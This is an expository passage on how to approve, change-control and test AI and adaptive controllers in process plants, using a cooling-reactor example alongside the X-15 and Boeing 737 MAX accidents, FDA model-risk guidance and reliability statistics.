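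Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put more weight on the controller's design. In their simulation, an 80 percent loss of effectiveness on one tail surface took the aircraft outside the conditions its controller was designed for. With a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof, the aircraft survived the same fault. They claim that such a controller would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely, but a simulation can't establish that. They had no flight recordings from the accident and assumed the size of the fault, and their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, although the real one did. NASA's account uses telemetry and also explains why several people missed the warnings.

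The X-15 accident is only one case, and an aircraft can break up faster than a reactor operator can diagnose an alarm. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA still plans to use adaptive control on its Space Launch System rocket, with concepts borrowed from the X-15, according to its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

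### What a safety guarantee assumes

Newer methods try to make learning safe from the first step. A typical one starts with a controller that engineers already trust and lets the learning program try only actions that should keep the process within its limits, with a margin for the model's error. As data come in, the margin shrinks and the program may try more actions. Such a method guarantees that the temperature will stay under its limit, either always or with a stated probability, but only if the starting controller is safe, the real process lies within the assumed margin, and disturbances stay below an assumed size.

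Any of those conditions can fail on the reactor without an alarm. A thermometer that always reads low violates the common assumption that measurement errors average out to zero. A contaminated ingredient may start a second reaction that no model in the assumed range includes. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the models behind adaptive controllers may hold only near one operating point, and that a proof that allows for omitted dynamics and equipment limits no longer covers every starting condition. The 2026 *Foundations* paper still describes robustness to disturbances and omitted dynamics as an active line of research. An approver should ask for a guarantee's assumptions in plant terms, such as degrees, litres per minute and named recipes.

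Someone then has to check that the assumptions still hold. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, propose attaching to each automatic decision the assumptions it relies on and monitoring them while the system runs. They write about telecom networks and have not yet tested the idea experimentally, but one of their concerns applies directly to a chemical plant, which is that controllers that each behave acceptably may interfere with one another through a shared resource. If two reactors with adaptive controllers draw on one cooling-water main, each controller may lower its estimate of how well its own coils cool whenever the other reactor takes more water.

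### Nobody chose the new value

Suppose the owner approves the reactor's controller in January with b̂ at 0.100. By June, the controller has lowered b̂ to 0.094 and opens the valve further at every stage of the batch, although nobody has approved the new value.

When a controller changes its own parameters, whoever approved the update law and its bounds can still fairly be asked to account for the result, because they in effect approved every value within those bounds. That is reasonable when there is one parameter and an engineer can simulate its whole range. With continuous learning in a large network, no one can inspect all the controllers that might result. The vendor wrote the learning method but may never see the data, the plant owner supplied the data but may not understand the method, and the operator chose neither. In that case, the owner's decision to let the controller learn was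 the last one a person made, so the owner should expect to answer for it, whatever else the law requires in a particular industry.

Operators learn over months how the controller usually behaves, but that knowledge can become outdated when the controller changes. A valve opening that would have looked like a fault in January may be normal in June. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest designing training so that it can change along with the AI. It would be unfair to blame operators for misreading the controller's behaviour after an update that nobody told them about.

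Maintenance staff can also lose a warning. The better the controller compensates for scale, the less anyone notices that the coils need cleaning.

### A procedure for changes

The three nuclear regulators expect owners to keep an AI that operates equipment consistent with a change-control process settled in advance, but they don't spell out its steps. A workable version for a process plant has seven:

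1. List what may change. The objective, the safety limits and the update law itself stay locked.
2. Set bounds on each value and on how fast it may move. Where the safe range depends on the stage of the process, the bounds must too.
3. Test each change before it takes effect, on past batches, on simulated faults and with the fallback controller. A retrained model should also run in shadow mode, in which it receives live data but nothing uses its outputs.
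4. Name the person who approves the change, and block any update that arrives without that approval, including one from the vendor.
5. Record the old and new values, the data behind them, the test results, the approver and the time of the change, so that an investigator can tell which controller was running at any given minute.
6. Set alarms for drift, the loss of accuracy as the process moves away from the data behind the model.
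7. Prepare a way back to an earlier version or to the fallback controller, and rehearse it.

The drift alarms have to cover two problems that CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish. In data drift, the original data no longer represent what the plant is doing, for example after a change of recipe. In model drift, the model no longer describes the process accurately, for example when scale builds up. An alarm on unfamiliar inputs can detect the new recipe but may miss the scale, which shows up in the forecast errors or in b̂. The regulators also warn that retraining can introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its training data, so a new version needs testing even if it is only meant to correct drift.

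### The procedure on fouled coils

In the two updates worked earlier, b̂ fell from 0.100 to 0.085 in four minutes, but scale takes weeks to build up. If b really fell that fast, the likelier causes would be a failing pump or a faster reaction, and both call for an alarm. The owner therefore lets the controller propose a new b̂ only between batches, using data from the whole batch and correcting for the temperature of the incoming water. The value may fall by at most 0.001 per batch, and it may rise only after a recorded cleaning, because scale stays on the coils until they are cleaned. This last rule alone would have stopped the faulty thermometer from raising b̂ to 0.105.

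The reaction sets the lower bound on b. At its peak, it adds 5.5 degrees per step, and the controller may open the valve to 60 percent at most, so b must be at least 5.5/60, or about 0.092. With b at 0.08, the controller held the tank at 80 °C in the quiet stage, but at the peak the coils would remove only 4.8 degrees per step. Even with a perfect estimate of b, the temperature would climb by 0.7 degrees every two minutes, then faster as the reaction sped up. The owner sets an alarm at 0.097 and forbids new batches below 0.094, which leaves at least three batches in which to arrange a cleaning.

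Before approving a lower value, the engineer checks how much heat the cooling water carries away. If it is as much as before at the same valve opening and tank temperature, the coils are probably fine and the engineer should look for another cause.

A production manager may suggest raising the valve limit to 70 percent instead of stopping to clean. Even at 0.08 degrees per percent of valve opening, that would give 5.6 degrees of cooling per step, just enough for the peak. But it would give the AI more control authority, which needs separate approval. It also wouldn't restore the cooling available to the automatic shutdown. With the valve fully open, the fouled coils would remove 8 degrees per step instead of the 10 the shutdown's designers assumed. The engineer responsible for the SIS therefore needs to see b̂ as well.

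Rolling back to an earlier model can cause errors because the plant may have changed since that model was approved. If the engineer returns to January's 0.100 when the coils are at 0.094, the controller overestimates its cooling again. Here feedback would limit the error at the peak to about a third of a degree. In a process that tolerates less error, a fallback controller tuned for dirty coils would be safer than the last approved version.

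Updating should also stop automatically when the operator takes manual control, a limiter overrides the AI or a sensor check fails. Adams had to remember a separate step to disengage his system while he was struggling to fly the aircraft.

The reactor is an easy case because b has a physical meaning that an engineer can check against the water. A retrained neural network has no such number, but its owner can still run the old and new versions on the same recorded and simulated situations, examine any where their valve openings differ, and keep the outer limits on the valve unchanged.

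### A frozen model ages too

Supporters of adaptation reply that refusing to update a model can also be dangerous. A model tested in January may be wrong by June even if nobody has changed it. CISA and its partners warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, and they advise owners to update and validate models regularly. Hussain adds in *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* that adaptation can reduce errors and improve the margin against instability, provided the dynamics left out of the model have little effect.

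In the reactor, though, the frozen model's error was easier to notice. Anyone who checked could see that its forecasts were consistently wrong and that the tank settled a degree too warm. An owner who freezes a model should therefore keep an alarm on the forecast error and set a date to revalidate the model, because freezing alone only postpones the problem.

How much a controller should be allowed to change itself depends largely on how fast the plant changes compared with how fast a person can review an update. A descending X-15 went from almost no air to dense air within minutes, too fast for an engineer to approve each new gain. Some catalysts and cell cultures change within hours, so letting the controller adjust a few parameters within set limits may be safer than keeping a fixed model that soon becomes wrong. In this reactor, scale builds up on the coils slowly enough that the engineer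 has days to review each new value. Continuous learning would remove that review and improve accuracy by one degree at most.

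## Deciding how much evidence each change requires

An owner can move the reactor's AI from advice to closed-loop control without changing its model, as the shrinking timeout showed. The case for asking for more evidence anyway is that the same error can do more harm once the AI moves the valve.

Closed-loop control requires more evidence than advice partly because no operator checks each action before it takes effect. If operators catch nine out of ten harmful recommendations, ten such errors lead to one wrong valve position when the AI only advises, but to ten in closed loop.

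Errors also take effect sooner and repeat. The advisory AI made 20 recommendations a day, whereas a controller that acts every two minutes sets the valve 720 times a day. If one output in 10,000 is badly wrong, the advisory AI produces an error about every 500 days and the controller about every 14 days. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the controller recalculates two minutes later. The dangerous ones have a lasting cause, such as a false reading or the settings for another recipe, because the controller repeats them until something stops it. An owner who installs the same software on several reactors can repeat the error on all of them. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn of such common-cause failures when several nuclear sites share an AI system.

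Under adaptive control, test results also go out of date, because the controller changes after it is tested. How much they still prove depends on what could have changed since the test.

These reasons explain why the evidence should increase, but not by how much.

### Influence and consequence

The best-developed answer comes from medicine. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a standard, ASME V&V 40, for judging whether a physics-based computer model of a medical device is good enough for a particular use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied its central ideas to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). That guidance covers AI that produces information for decisions about drug safety, effectiveness or quality, including decisions made during manufacturing.

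The guidance dates from January 2025 and is not binding, and in mid-2026 the agency's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still listed it as a draft. The commissioner and the chief AI officer have since left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports uncertainty about how fast the agency's AI plans will proceed.

The method starts with the question the model helps to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use. It then rates two things separately:

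- Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the answer were wrong. The FDA recommends considering both the severity of the harm and its probability.

Together they determine the model risk, which is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. This risk depends on how the model is used, so the same model can be low risk in one application and high risk in another.

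The guidance gives two hypothetical examples. In one, an AI alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours in case of a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI checks whether every vial of an injectable drug is filled to the right level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before release, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

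Tian, an FDA scientist, applies the same method to a predictive controller in *AI/ML* (2026), a set of workshop slides that give the authors' views and not the agency's. The controller is a neural network that forecasts the concentration of the active ingredient in a continuously blended powder and adjusts the incoming mixture. A separate instrument checks the blend with near-infrared light so that the plant can divert bad material. Because of that check, Tian rates the model's influence as medium. Tian rates the consequence as high and the model risk as medium.

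The vial inspector and the blend controller therefore get the same overall rating, although one looks at finished vials and the other controls a process. With so few grades, the overall rating can stay the same even when a system's influence increases, so an approver should also keep the two ratings that were combined and the reasons for them.

The FDA wants the amount of work to match the model's risk. For a high-risk model, it expects stricter performance criteria and more detail about the data, training and tests. For some low-risk models, it may ask for very little. If a person works with the AI, the tests should measure how they perform together. The guidance doesn't set a number of tests or a maximum error rate for any level of risk, so specialists still have to agree on those.

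It is more specific about what to do when the evidence falls short. The company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, add safeguards, choose a different kind of model, or narrow or abandon its use. On the reactor, a second thermometer may therefore be a better use of money than another six months of testing.

### Rating the reactor AI

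The FDA wrote its method to protect patients, but the reasoning also applies to reactor safety. Suppose the question is "Is the cooling right for this stage of the batch?" A wrong answer can start a runaway reaction, so the decision consequence is high. The FDA says to rate consequence without regard to how the model is used, so it stays high in all three control roles, and only the model's influence can change.

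These are one engineer's plausible ratings, and another might differ by a grade:

| Control role | Other evidence about the cooling | Influence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, with a real check | Operator compares a second measurement before moving the valve | Low | Medium |
| Advice, with approval out of habit | None before the valve moves | High | High |
| Closed loop, with independent safeguards | Outer limits and the SIS, each with its own sensor | Medium | Medium |
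| Closed loop, with safeguards on the AI's own thermometer | None that would reveal a false reading | High | High |
| Adaptive, one parameter within tested bounds | As in closed loop, plus an engineer's check of each new value | Medium | Medium |
| Adaptive, continuous learning in a large network | Outer limits and the SIS, but no review of new versions | High | High |

The second row ranks above the third, so an AI that only advises can carry a higher model risk than one that moves the valve. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a drug maker that had used an AI tool to write its product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When investigators found gaps in the company's process validation, its representatives reportedly said the AI had not flagged the requirements. The tool had no access to any equipment, but its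 advice was influential because nobody else had supplied the missing knowledge.

The third row depends on an imperfect analogy with Tian's blend controller. Diverting bad powder wastes the powder but ends the problem, while shutting down a reactor still leaves a hot, reacting mixture in the tank. An owner can use the SIS to justify a medium rating for influence, but shouldn't also use it to justify a medium rating for consequence.

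Neither of the method's two ratings accounts for a model that adapts. The FDA deals with such models separately, under maintenance over the life of the product. It expects manufacturers to anticipate and evaluate the changes a model makes to itself, and to repeat parts of the original assessment if the changes affect performance. Two controllers can therefore have the same model risk at approval, even though the evidence for one goes out of date much sooner.

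Adaptation can also raise the influence without anyone noticing. In the earlier example of the deposit on the thermometer, the adaptive controller made its own forecast error disappear, and that error was one of the other pieces of evidence that justified a medium rating.

The FDA's device centre is considering a scheme that rates autonomy directly, and in August 2026 the agency asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), one axis of the scheme runs from giving information to taking clinical action autonomously, and the other rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The scheme resembles the chart from the three nuclear regulators. Autonomy is easier to rate than influence because an engineer can determine it from the system's settings. Influence takes more work to establish, but rating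 it accounts for cases where the operator approves everything the AI recommends.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

For hazards such as explosions, process engineers can put numbers on the same reasoning. A layer-of-protection analysis multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. All the figures here are illustrative, including the target of at most one explosion per 100,000 years of running the reactor.

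Suppose the advisory AI makes one harmful recommendation a year. The operator misses one in ten, and the SIS and the relief system each fail one time in a hundred when needed.

1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

That is one explosion in 100,000 years, which just meets the target. Changing one figure at a time gives the other cases:

| Arrangement | Harmful AI outputs per year | Operator misses | Explosions per year | Compared with target |
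|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, operator checks | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | Meets it |
| Advice, strong automation bias | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 times too high |
| Closed loop, no other change | 1 | No check | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too high |
| Closed loop, better AI | 0.1 | No check | 1 in 100,000 | Meets it |
| Closed loop, extra layer that fails 0.1 | 1 | No check | 1 in 100,000 | Meets it |

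To remove the operator's check, the owner needs either an AI that errs a tenth as often or another safeguard as effective as the operator's check was assumed to be.

The second row, where automation bias makes operators miss half of the harmful recommendations, matters just as much. In that case the advisory system already exceeds the target fivefold, and moving to closed loop only doubles the risk. An owner who demands extensive evidence before closing the loop but has never tested the operators is examining the smaller of the two problems.

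The first figure in the calculation, one harmful output a year, is the hardest to support. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of a complex AI system's safety. Engineers therefore cannot look up this figure as they can for many valves and relays. The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how rarely a closed-loop AI must produce harmful outputs. The limit is one in ten years, and the owner can ask whether any realistic test programme could demonstrate that.

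If none could, the extra layer is usually the better choice. For example, a small conventional controller with its own thermometer and fixed rules could hold the cooling valve above a minimum opening for each stage of the batch. Engineers have established ways to estimate how often such a device fails.

For an adaptive controller, the first figure applies only to the tested version. If a small set of parameters can change within bounds, the owner can use the worst error rate found anywhere in that range. The owner has no such worst case for a large network that learns continuously, and might cautiously assume ten harmful outputs a year. That assumption gives one explosion in 1,000 years and leaves the other layers to reduce the risk a hundredfold.

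### When the multiplication is wrong

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. The failure of one safeguard must not make another more likely to fail, and the fault that misled the AI must not also disable the safeguards.

A shared thermometer breaks both conditions. Suppose one in ten of the harmful recommendations comes from a thermometer that reads low, and the SIS uses the same thermometer. In those cases the SIS never acts. The other nine tenths contribute almost the same risk as before, but these cases add

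0.1 per year × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The total is about eleven times the target. If the operator also relies on that thermometer, the operator's 0.1 also becomes 1, and the total rises to about one explosion in 1,000 years, a hundred times the target. Each safeguard still has the same good record when tested alone.

Each safeguard must also be able to prevent the explosion without help from the others. In Louisville the relief system opened, but it was far too small. For that reaction its probability of failure was close to 1, however reliably it opened on time. Similarly, an operator who needs nine minutes when the process allows eight fails every time. An owner can't use good training results to claim a failure probability of 0.1 for that operator.

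Some dependencies don't come from shared wiring or sensors. If the same contractor calibrates both thermometers with the same faulty instrument, both will read low. If the owner postpones the yearly SIS test because the AI has been running smoothly, the SIS's probability of failure slowly rises above 0.01. The AI's smooth running can also raise the operator's probability of failure above 0.1.

With any such calculation, an approver should therefore ask for a list of the evidence for each probability and a list of everything that two layers share, including sensors, power, software, networks and maintenance staff.

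### The Boeing 737 MAX

In a well-documented aviation case, a company gave an automatic function more authority while part of the safety assessment fell out of date. The function followed fixed rules written by engineers and contained no AI, so its failure can't be blamed on learning or opaque software.

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines and mounted them further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle to the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS activated only at high speed and only when both the angle and the acceleration were high. It could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time.

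During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Moving the tail has less effect on the nose at low speed, so the engineers raised the limit on that movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the old limit. They also dropped the requirement for high acceleration, because the new situations didn't involve it. After these changes, a false reading from one angle sensor could activate MCAS.

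The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. Those engineers helped decide how much of the checking the FAA would delegate to Boeing.

The hazard rating also relied on pilots recognising an unintended activation and countering it promptly, as the US National Transportation Safety Board explained in 2019. Boeing classed such an activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". A higher rating would have called the single sensor into question, because US certification practice does not accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Boeing had tried out unintended MCAS movements in a simulator, but without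 simulating the false sensor reading that could cause them, so the test pilots didn't face the other alarms that such a reading sets off.

The final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, also from 2020, found that Boeing assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic.

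On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer. The aircraft then crashed, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. When the aircraft entered service, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

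In terms of the layer calculation, Boeing had counted the pilots as a reliable safeguard without testing them against the fault that occurred. The same false reading triggered MCAS and filled the cockpit with alarms, so the initiating fault and the pilots' failure were not independent. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the tail motor. The pilots were therefore a safeguard that worked some of the time, like the operator who misses half of the bad recommendations.

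Before allowing the aircraft to fly again, the FAA required MCAS to compare readings from two independent sensors, to activate only once for each high-angle event, and never to move the tail so far that the pilots couldn't overcome it with the control column. Pilot training also improved, but the redesign no longer depended on pilots reacting within four seconds.

The official reports also blame commercial pressure, weak oversight and poor communication, so the larger movement limit was only one of several causes. For someone approving a process controller, the most useful detail is that the change looked ordinary. Engineers had a sound reason for each step, and the function kept its name. A rule requiring that any increase in control authority reopen the hazard assessment, and that everyone who relied on the old assessment receive the new one, would have prompted the right people to review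 the change.

### When less evidence is enough

One objection to this approach is that the consequences of an error matter far more than the AI's autonomy. An AI that runs an office building's cooling without supervision can make people uncomfortable, while one that only advises an engineer on the size of a relief valve can contribute to deaths years later. In the layer calculation, removing the operator multiplied the risk by ten, but an explosion is much more than ten times as bad as a spoiled batch.

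This objection is right when an owner has to divide a limited budget between different uses of AI. The valve-sizing advice should get more scrutiny than the office cooling, whatever their levels of autonomy. But the objection doesn't help with a single cooling valve on a single reactor. The worst outcome there is the same in every control role, but the number of other things that have to fail first differs.

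A tightly bounded closed loop can also be safer than poor advice. Suppose fixed limits outside the AI make 99 out of 100 of its errors harmless, so that one harmful output a year becomes one in a hundred years. With the same SIS and relief system, the closed loop leads to one explosion in a million years, while the advisory system with strong automation bias leads to one in 20,000 years, or fifty times as many. The closed loop is safer because the limits stop far more errors than the operator it removed was catching.

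This works only if the limits stay in force when the AI's software fails and every setting they permit is safe at the time. A single range for the whole batch, such as 35 to 60 percent, doesn't qualify, but a separate minimum for each stage could. If an owner can show that the limits meet both conditions, most of the evidence should be about the limits, and the AI operating within them needs much less. The three nuclear regulators accept a related argument for AI that takes over handling work in a sealed glove box, where the reduction in workers' radiation dose may far outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the box.

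Requiring a lot of evidence can also delay a switch to better control. In Tian's case study, which used a digital model of the blending line, a large disturbance pushed the concentration 1.6 percent off target under the neural-network controller, compared with 4.4 and 37 percent under two versions of a conventional controller. If results like these hold in a real plant, each year of delay means more bad material.

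IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a paper from the drug industry's international association, warns that regulators may hold digital systems to a higher standard than people because they are less familiar with them. It adds that setting a fair standard for AI that performs in a human-like way would require measuring human performance. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but measuring human performance is a reasonable request. If operators miss half of the dangerous situations, requiring an AI to miss none could keep the operators in place even if the AI would miss fewer.

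One study offers some evidence on whether regulatory review itself causes the delay. *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study by FDA staff of at least 15 approved applications from eight companies between 2012 and 2025. All used process models, though not necessarily AI. The agency approved 12 an average of 20.3 days before their target dates, and the other three were late for reasons unrelated to the models.

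That counts against the claim that reviewers delay such models. But the study covered only approved applications, so it omitted any company that gave up or never tried, and its dates don't include the time companies spent preparing the evidence. Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official, told Eglovitch that with 15 applications in 13 years, the approach was still an outlier.

The case for waiting depends on the present risk and on how wrong the claims for the AI might be. Suppose the reactor under manual control has a risk of 5 explosions in 100,000 years, and the vendor claims the AI would reduce that to 1. If there is a one in ten chance that the AI shares a thermometer with the SIS and the operator's display, its real risk could be 100 in 100,000. The AI's average risk is then about 11, about twice the present risk, so the owner should wait and trace the wiring. If manual control had a risk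 of 50 in 100,000, the AI would be the better choice even with that doubt, but tracing the wiring first would still be worthwhile because it takes only a few days.

According to Mintz, the FDA's device centre is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative-AI devices before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. On a reactor, this approach suits errors that show up early and cost little, such as poor yield or excess steam use. It is poorly suited to explosion risks, because the first clear sign of a problem may be the accident.

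The two kinds of error often occur at different times in the same batch, so an owner can compromise. The AI could control the valve in the quiet stage, when there is plenty of time to correct a bad move, and go back to giving advice near the peak. The plant would get some of the benefit immediately, and the engineers could judge the AI's moves in closed loop before deciding whether to let it control the valve near the peak too.

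## Producing the evidence

Under the layer calculation, the closed-loop AI may produce at most one harmful output in ten years, or one a year if the owner adds another safeguard. The owner has to support that figure with tests, but there is no standard list of tests. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that a study for the NRC found gaps in nuclear guidance, including that initial test programmes may omit AI. Dennis adds that without guidance, the applicant and the reviewer find it hard to judge whether the evidence is complete.

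It makes sense to start testing where a mistake does no harm. CISA and its partners recommend beginning on equipment built for testing, then moving to realistic systems outside production, and only then to the live plant. For the reactor, this sequence could consist of seven tests.

### The tests in order

The easiest test to run is a replay of plant history. Engineers feed the AI recorded data from batches kept out of its training and compare each forecast with the next reading. This shows how accurate the model is and what it does when a reading freezes or goes missing, but not what the AI's own control actions would have done. If the AI recommends a setting of 55 percent when the operator had chosen 45, the record contains only the temperatures that followed the operator's setting.

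A simulation can show the effect of 55 percent, to the extent that its model of the tank is accurate. It also lets engineers inject faults that nobody would deliberately cause in a full reactor, such as a thermometer that drifts low or a pump that stops at the peak. Each run has to be long enough for slow consequences to appear. Misra and colleagues have the plant profile or the test software set the minimum length, so that the AI under test can't shorten it. Engineers also have to set the pass limits beforehand. A simulation predicts what an action will do but doesn't determine whether to allow it, as Belter and Głąbowski point out about simulated copies of telecom networks.

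A simulator's main weakness is that it contains only the hazards its builders knew about. A simulator built at the Louisville plant would probably have left out the sugar's violent decomposition.

A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the real PLC, network and operator screens, but the tank and its chemistry are still simulated. It reveals faults in the connections, such as the AI sending a valve command as 0.55 when the PLC expects 55, or the fallback controller failing to start after a power cut. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether their own tests covered details such as operating-system versions and communication protocols.

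In shadow mode, the AI runs on live data from the real process, which reflects noise, deposits and calibration errors that the simulator may have lacked. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that a model may perform differently in use than in tests because of biased data, different hardware or environmental conditions. But the old controller still operates the valve, so shadow mode doesn't test how the AI responds to the results of its own moves.

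In an advisory trial, operators carry out the AI's recommendations that they accept. The trial shows how well the operators and the AI work together, and for the first time, it shows how the tank responds to some of the AI's recommended moves.

The AI then controls the valve within narrow limits. For example, it could be allowed to set the valve within 3 percentage points of the fallback controller's opening, only in the quiet stage and with an engineer present. A 3-point change moves the temperature by about 0.3 °C in two minutes, so there is time to notice a bad move. Having an engineer present is one way to follow the advice of CISA and its partners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Narrow limits can hide a fault, though, because a controller that would otherwise swing the valve between 40 and 60 percent open can't do so within 3 points.

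Finally, the owner widens the limits one at a time, perhaps the valve range first, then later stages of the batch, then night shifts. If two limits change together and something goes wrong, engineers may not be able to tell which change caused it. Good results in the quiet stage are weak evidence of good results at the peak, so each extension needs its own record of results.

The table gives criteria for starting each test, stopping it immediately, and sending the AI back to an earlier test. The numbers are illustrative.

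| Test | Start when | Stop when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Engineers have 100 batches that the AI was not trained on, with calibration records | Forecasts miss by more than 1.5 °C in over 1 percent of steps | Errors cluster in one recipe or season: collect more data and rebuild the model |
| Simulation with faults | The simulator reproduces past batches, upsets included, within 1 °C | A run passes 88 °C before the AI hands over control | The simulator disagrees with plant history: replay |
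| Hardware in the loop | The AI has handled 300 simulated faults without a failure | A command outside the limits gets through, or the fallback doesn't start | The fault lies in the AI and not in the connections: simulation |
| Shadow mode | Every switch to the fallback has worked, and the AI's connection is read-only | The AI slows the live control system | Forecasts miss by more than 1.5 °C twice in a row in two batches: replay with the new data |
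| Advisory trial | Three months in shadow mode have covered every recipe, and operators have a second measurement to check | An operator accepts advice that an engineer judges dangerous | Operators approve without checking: shadow mode |
| Closed loop, narrow limits | The limiter works on the real valve, and operators have passed takeover tests | The limiter blocks a move, two sensors disagree, or the operator wants to stop | Two unexplained stops occur in a month: shadow mode |
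| Closed loop, wider limits | Six months have passed at the present limits without an unexplained stop | As for narrow limits | Any harmful output, even one that the limiter blocked: narrow limits or earlier |

The owner should set these criteria before testing starts and give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the project's schedule, because a team that is running late can easily persuade itself that a stop was a glitch. Operators also need to know that they may stop the AI without asking permission, which wasn't clear to some of them at Yokkaichi.

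### What a good advisory record proves

Suppose the AI has advised operators for a year, making 20 recommendations a day, and the reactor has had no trouble. This record does not prove that the AI can safely control the valve, for three reasons.

Operators filtered the AI's advice, so the plant's accident record would look the same whether the AI made no dangerous recommendations or made ten and the operators refused them all.

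While the AI only gave advice, it also never had to work in conditions produced by its own unadjusted settings. Suppose it tends to recommend slightly too little cooling, and operators, who like round numbers, usually set the valve a few points higher. Neither they nor the engineers may notice the error. In closed loop nobody rounds up, so the tank runs warmer than in any recorded batch, and the AI has to choose its next moves in conditions where nobody has checked its forecasts.

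A one-year trial may be too short to include rare conditions. If a cooling pump fails once in 20 years on average, the trial has about a 5 percent chance of including a failure.

The record does show that the data connection and screens worked for a year, and how accurate the forecasts were for the recipes and weather that occurred. It also shows how the operators and the AI performed together, which is the right evidence for leaving the AI in an advisory role. If engineers judge every recommendation, including those the operators refused, they can also estimate the AI's own error rate. The plant therefore has to save refused recommendations, along with the sensor readings at the time, from the first day of the trial.

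### How many years without a failure

Suppose harmful actions occur at random at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound. At any higher rate, a clean record that long would have a chance of less than 1 in 20.

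| Claim about harmful actions | Failure-free years for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Years for 95% confidence if one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 a year | 3 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| At most 1 in 10 years | 30 | 46 | 47 |
| At most 1 in 100 years | 300 | 460 | 474 |

Yokogawa's controller at Yokkaichi first ran in closed loop for 35 days without an operator taking over. By this formula, those 35 days alone can't rule out a rate as high as 31 harmful actions a year. Four trouble-free years would lower that limit to 0.75 a year, if the same version ran throughout and the plant recorded every harmful action.

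A good controller can also fail a long test. If its true rate is one harmful action in 100 years, a tenth of the rate the owner can accept, a 30-year test still has about a one in four chance of including at least one.

The same problem affects ordinary safety software. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has such tables for existing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that they appear only in an informative annex, and that the standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. The standard's lowest grade of continuously operating safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and even this requires 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years, under the formula. Bishop writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can bound the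 rate of unsafe failures, but that in practice the bound is not low enough for systems such as avionics.

The formula also works for counts. If none of n recommendations is harmful, the upper bound on the harmful fraction is 3/n. A year of advice gives 7,300 recommendations, so at best the record shows that fewer than 1 in about 2,400 is harmful. A controller that acts every two minutes makes 262,800 moves a year. At that error rate, up to about 108 of them could be harmful.

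All these figures assume that the test conditions resemble future ones and that engineers notice and count every AI failure, including harmful moves that the limiter blocks. The trials must also be independent, which consecutive valve moves are not. A thermometer that was accurate at noon is usually still accurate two minutes later, so 720 good moves in a day are closer to one test than to 720. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor needs additional evidence to rule out pessimistic reasons for a lack of failures. On the reactor, one such reason would be that no sensor drifted during the trial.

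### Identical reactors and new versions

An owner with five identical reactors could collect 30 reactor-years in six calendar years. Pooling the records is legitimate if all five reactors use the same software version, limits, sensors and recipes, and if every site reports its failures. The result is an average for the group. If one reactor makes a product that involves a more violent reaction, the other four provide little evidence about that reactor.

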